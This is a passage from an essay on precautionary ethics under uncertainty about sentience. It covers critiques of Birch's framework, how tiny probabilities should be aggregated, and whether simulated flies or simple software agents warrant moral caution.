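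Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that anyone can draw this line without arbitrary choices. They ask why Birch dismisses sentience in plants as speculation but takes theories based on the midbrain seriously. They also expect the panels to favour people. No ordinary panel would agree to demolish London to prevent the insect deaths there, but Birch's principles don't clearly explain why not. Simulations raise a similar difficulty, because Birch's candidates include artificial systems with markers based on global workspace theory. A loose reading of this criterion could include the agent-based fly with a few dozen lines of workspace code.

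Another reply is to ignore tiny probabilities altogether. This can be reckless when there are many independent risks. If each of a million actions has a separate one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, there is a 63% chance of at least one death. But a million agents that follow the same rules are probably either all sentient or all not, so ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that the whole group is sentient would almost certainly do no harm. This is a better defence of ignoring simple agents than of ignoring insects, which are much more likely to be sentient. It also doesn't help someone who thinks the agents definitely have a small degree of sentience.

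Some people will reject any principle that puts insects or programs ahead of people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not choose between accepting the radical conclusion and rejecting the principles that lead to it.

Simple precautions are easier to justify than exact moral weights are to work out. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who are about to fill a sealed building with poison gas when one hears what might be a knock. It would be reckless to carry on just because the sound could have been the wind. Sandberg's rule that an emulated animal should be treated like the original is similarly cautious, and for a neuron-level fly it might only require leaving out simulated injuries that the experiment doesn't need. For the million agent-based flies, the closest equivalent would be to run no more than the work requires, which most programmers already do to save computing time.
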